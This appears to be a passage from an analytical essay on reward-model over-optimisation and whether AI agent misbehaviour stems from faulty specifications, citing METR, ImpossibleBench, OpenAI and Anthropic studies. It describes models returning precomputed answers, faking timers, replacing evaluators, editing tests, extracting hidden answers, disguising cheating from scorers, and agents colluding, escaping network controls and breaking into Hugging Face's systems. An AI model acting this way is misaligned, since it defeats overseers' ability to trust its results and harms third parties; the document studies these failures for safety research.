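Reward models are a practical way to give a system a great deal of information about what people want, and researchers have measured how far they can be relied on to guide a search. In the classic experiment, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

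In their curve for best-of-n selection, d(α − βd), the distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For n answers,

d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

From this we can calculate how many answers it takes before the true score starts to fall. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or about 147 answers, where it equals 1. It is still 0.95 with 1,000 answers, falls to 0.66 with 60,000, and returns to its starting level of zero only at about 24 million. Drawing more answers leads to over-optimisation slowly because d grows slowly with the number of answers.

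Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β ln d), with its own values of α and β, which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using d to compare optimisation methods.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that two kinds of error shape how the true score changes as optimization against a proxy increases. The first is random noise in the proxy score. If the noise has the same variance as true quality, on average only half of an answer's apparent advantage is real. The proxy then overstates the improvement, but the true score still rises. The second kind, which causes most of the decline in the true score, occurs on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training,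 the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The decline was gentler with larger reward models.

More human judgements helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Gao and colleagues also used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the effect of collecting fresh comparisons as training proceeds. If designers cover the same total distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the final score should rise by

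βd ln k.

Each doubling of the number of stages helps by the same amount, whether from one to two or from four to eight, which suggests that each further update to the objective helps less. This agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's finding that updating the objective helps. But it is a prediction based on simplifying assumptions, and they expected it to fail once the stages became very short.

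### What more human judgements can buy

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more data. A follow-up from September 2026 proposes one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K, which equals d² in the earlier notation, is how far the designers let the system move from its starting point.

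The mathematics resembles choosing the tallest person from a crowd. The tallest of m people stands further above the average as m grows, but only in proportion to about √(ln m). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can only help someone pick the best of those. Once K reaches about ln M, further optimisation therefore brings no gain in true reward, even in the best case, and risks reducing it.

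To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward rose almost linearly with √(ln M). A straight line explained 97–99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and about 95–96% when noise reversed about a third of the judgements. A line in ln M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost equally well, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

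The gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. If it is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. Designers can keep improving a learned objective by collecting more comparisons, but they cannot expect it to support unlimited optimisation.

These results largely confirm the earlier finding of initial gains followed by over-optimisation. They also show that the amount of data limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad and colleagues also point to work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall when developers trained a language model directly on preferences, so removing one proxy, the separate reward model, does not remove the problem.

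In both experiments a reward model replaced the human judges, so neither measured the mistakes people make about what they want or what they are looking at. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

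## Whether recent failures of AI agents are failures of specification

Newer language models can manipulate a proxy deliberately. Agents built on them write and run their own code, so they can read a scoring program, alter it, or look for the answer elsewhere. If the specification reply is right, they do these things because somebody stated their objective badly, and stating it better should stop them.

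### Cheating on clearly stated tasks

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found many such cases while testing models on programming and AI research. It had tried the tasks on people and language models beforehand to make sure that the instructions were clear and that cheating was difficult. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already calculated the right answer to check the result, and o3's program found that answer and returned it. The program also interfered with the timer, so it seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always gave full marks.

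METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on the HCAST tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on the RE-Bench tasks, which implies at least 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks o3 did it at some point in every run. RE-Bench lets the model see the whole scoring function, which may make the function easier to bypass and may also prompt the model to try. The figures come from an early version of o3, and METR thinks it may have missed many cases.

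Misunderstanding explains at most some of these cases. After o3 planned its trick with the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did fit the user's intention. METR contrasts o3 with the boat that went in circles in Coast Runners and had no general knowledge of what people expect in a race.

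METR also varied the wording of a task, adding one of four instructions and running o3 20 times with each. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. It planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, though METR acknowledges that o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived. A count of 14 in 20 is compatible with true rates from about 46% to 88%, so METR could have missed a modest effect of wording. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports separate tests in four scenarios, one adapted from METR's, in which o3 again hacked far more than four other models, often after being told not to.

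The hacks didn't need much creativity. METR describes them as straightforward and easy to detect, and GenProg's random mutations had done something similar by deleting the answer files. Better wording hardly helped, because o3 already had a clear instruction.

### The instruction and the training reward

An instruction is text that a model receives along with a task. The training reward is the score that shaped the model's parameters earlier, on many other tasks. Both are part of the specification in the broad sense, but a designer can get the instruction right and the reward wrong. METR points out that o3 earned no reward for its scores in these tests, and infers that o3 had learned to cheat because cheating earned reward in training, on tasks that were presumably similar.

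Suppose that an honest attempt at a training task passes an automatic check 60% of the time and a cheating attempt would pass 90% of the time if nobody noticed. A pass earns 1. If the developers detect cheating with probability q and then pay nothing, cheating earns

0.9 · (1 − q)

on average, so honest work pays better only if q is above one third. The instruction does not appear in this formula. A sentence that forbids cheating may lead the model to try it less often, but it does not change what a successful attempt earns.

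Impossible tasks strengthen the incentive to cheat. An honest attempt can never pass, so it earns nothing, and cheating has a higher expected reward even if the developers catch it 99% of the time. Developers can counter this by rewarding the model for reporting that it cannot do the task. If a pass earns 1 and a report earns 0.3, cheating on an impossible task is the better choice only when the developers detect less than 70% of it. But the model would also earn more by reporting failure on any task that it had less than a 30% chance of solving honestly. Developers have to choose a reward that discourages cheating without teaching the model to give up on hard tasks.

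### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses impossible tasks to measure cheating. It takes problems from two standard programming benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. For example, the description might require a function to return 2 for an input where the altered test expects 3. One version of each benchmark changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The researchers told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

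The first benchmark, LiveCodeBench, consists of short, self-contained problems, and the second, SWE-bench, consists of repairs to real programs spread over many files. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and on 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered answer. More capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench, but Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

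The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it, or that counted calls to a function so that the same input could produce two different answers. Zhong and colleagues call such methods "creative workarounds", and some of them may be creative under the standard definition. But changing a 3 to a 2 in a test file takes no creativity, and several models relied mainly on such edits.

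Zhong and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt. In the loosest version, they asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. In a slightly stricter version, they left out the request to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the short problems. In the strictest, they told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to the tests. In a separate experiment, they let the model end the task by asking for human help. The table gives results for the versions with contradictory tests.

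| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter wording | GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter wording | o3 | Short problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter wording | GPT-5 | Large programs | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter wording | Claude Opus 4.1 | Large programs | 55% | 50% |
| Option to ask for help | GPT-5 | Large programs | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help | o3 | Large programs | 49% | 12% |

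These results are much more favourable to the specification reply than METR's. Better wording almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems, but it reduced cheating on large programs by less than a fifth. The option to ask for help reduced it far more, though this changed what the model could do as well as what it read. The option also made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but they then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

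The people who wrote the strict prompt also knew that flawed tests were the problem, which designers often don't know in advance. A designer can include a general warning about flawed tests without having found one, but must first think of the possibility. Because every task was impossible, the percentages do not show how often models cheat when they could succeed honestly.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

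A year after its study of o3, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the program that passes a model its instructions and carries out its actions. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

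The cheating made the measurement almost useless. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR left out the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these figures as robust.

METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task forbids as well as the use of bugs in the test environment, so some of what it counts as cheating broke explicit rules. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But it published no comparison of different wordings for GPT-5.6 Sol, so this case does little to settle whether a better instruction would have prevented the cheating. The tricks required programming skill and some persistence, but probably nothing most people would call creative.

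METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A developer who improves a specification therefore can't take a fall in detected cheating as proof that the improvement worked. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

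### The Hugging Face incident

The cheating in these tests did no harm beyond spoiling the measurements. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made it clear that agents should use only the intended flaw and that any other approach would fail. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other, without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

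Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw involved did not allow an attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this problem affects 30–40% of the target programs, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

The discussions took place on a message board that agents had improvised on a shared internal service, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some got around the network controls, reached the internet and found login credentials that other people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials, together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to get into parts of its production infrastructure and copy private code and some internal data. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging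 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. An internal research model that OpenAI had not meant to release accounted for about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct flags without carrying out the attacks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way.

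METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classifiers judged that the main motive was interest in the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts for roughly 30%. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and the two motives overlap, since 97 agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 showed some interest in solutions or records. With either motive, the agents were pursuing a passing score.

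The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. They had read about such a check in a paper on ExploitGym, and their instructions said that other approaches would fail. The rule against other approaches was therefore clear enough to give them a reason to disguise their cheating, but it did not stop them from cheating.

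### Whether better instructions would have prevented the attack

The agents had enough information to tell what was allowed, and METR found that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some expressed ethical doubts, and one refused to take part. But among 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

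OpenAI's later experiments suggest that instructions can still make a large difference. In preliminary tests, agents compromised systems outside their task less than 1% as often with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt as with the lighter, more generic prompts it uses for research models. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, encourages a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Since the harness and the prompt changed together, the result does not show how much the wording contributed.

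Even a hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that attack outside systems may not be enough when many agents run at once. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If 3% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction cuts the number from 600 to six. In July, hundreds of agents began attacking after one found a way in and another reproduced it and shared the method.

People also had chances to intervene, but they faced the problem Wiener described, in which an operator has a working off switch but does not know that it is time to press it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents then overloaded the shared service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for responding to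 incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Whether the attack needed creativity

The attack was the most elaborate unforeseen solution discussed so far. Agents found security flaws that nobody had reported, and OpenAI describes one series of steps as "creative use of combinations of publicly available tools". At least some of this was creative by the standard definition, though a philosopher who thinks creativity requires curiosity or responsibility could still deny it.

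The break-in at Hugging Face took several days and many steps, and it did the same damage whether or not the agents were creative. If they only searched, then defenders of the deflationary view can no longer hope that search without creativity finds only crude loopholes. If the break-in shows that they were creative, then machines do more than search, and the deflationary view gives no reassurance about them.

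OpenAI's data are also consistent with the earlier calculation, in which longer searches find more loopholes. Agents were more likely to use the message board on harder tasks or when they spent longer reasoning. OpenAI values persistence because complex work requires it, but found that its models turned to forbidden methods more often the longer they worked.

Some agents in the incident ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help others. This is harder to explain as a search for the best score, since an agent that maximised only its own score would not do it, except perhaps when it had already given up hope of passing. Some agents did reason that they had little left to lose, but others wrote about helping their peers.

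METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR could not rule out that the model gave a misleading picture. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any omission important to its conclusions is marked in the report.

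### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's review of earlier training runs found faults in the reward. In one task, an agent was told to recreate a software library without access to the original program. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which contradicted the clear instruction.

In another task, an agent had to make a website post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and training rewarded that too. The instruction here was less complete, because it specified the result but did not rule out this way of getting it. OpenAI found that both cheating and probing for unauthorised access became more common during training that contributed to the research model.

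This evidence largely supports the reply that the fault lay in the specification. Training rewarded behaviour that the designers did not want, and the model later behaved that way in a test. But to fix the problem, the designers would have had to find the faulty rewards among a very large number of training tasks. Rewriting the instructions for ExploitGym would not have fixed it. OpenAI says that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through. It also says that unreliable infrastructure and subtle errors make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Designers also sometimes want an unexpected shortcut, such as move 37.

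In 2025 METR warned against punishing a model for cheating that a monitor detects, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR thought it safer, though harder, to fix the scoring function whenever the monitor finds an exploit. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large programs. In the earlier example, even the lowest of these rates would make honest work more rewarding than cheating on a solvable task, but none would do so on an impossible one. OpenAI's plans after the incident include reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour in training, and METR's warning would apply to any cheating those models fail to recognise.

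### When a correct specification is not enough

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that perform well in training and then competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations. It contrasts this with specification gaming, which requires a flaw in the specification. Langosco and colleagues, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), demonstrated the same effect in 2022. They describe an agent that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong goal", where "out-of-distribution" means in situations unlike those it trained on.

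*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game in which an agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. In training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. When the coin is somewhere else, such an agent can run skilfully past it. This failure requires no creativity, and it occurs even though the reward is specified correctly. If the two goals earn the same reward on every training level, more training on those levels cannot teach the agent to prefer the coin.

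*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation, in which a system becomes incompetent in new situations. The difference matters because better planning can fix incompetence but can make a wrong goal more harmful. If the coin agent became better at jumping over obstacles, it would reach the wrong place more reliably.

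Whether this counts as a failure of specification depends on whether "specification" includes the training environment. If it does, one can blame the levels and fix them by putting the coin in different places. But designers must first notice which features of training happen to coincide with the goal. There may be a great many, and checking the reward function will not reveal them because the reward function is correct.

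The Hugging Face agents' readiness to help one another may have begun this way. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes that the models generalised from this to improvised channels, even when the tool was unavailable and the agents had separate tasks, and that later training reinforced the habit. If OpenAI is right, misgeneralisation and a faulty reward both contributed, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the two can occur together. METR did not investigate the behaviour's origins in training.

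### Changing the instructions during training

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on how a faulty reward can lead to wider misbehaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of Anthropic's own programming tasks, whose checks it could fool. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began doing things the checks had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims and attempting to sabotage code.

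The researchers then changed the training instructions to present this kind of cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to disregard what people want when it is rewarded for cheating against its instructions, but not when its instructions permit the cheating.

This supports the specification reply, because the researchers prevented serious misbehaviour by rewording an instruction, without changing the reward. Preventing the cheating also worked. Both remedies change the specification, and neither depends on whether the model is creative.

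But the experiment also shows how hard it can be to predict the effect of a specification. Nobody could have foreseen the sabotage by reading the reward, which gave no credit for it. The instruction that worked permitted something the designers did not want and a careful author would have forbidden. After further safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. The model learned different things from the same reward depending on the instruction that came with it, so designers have to test the reward and the instruction together, in the kinds of work the model will do.
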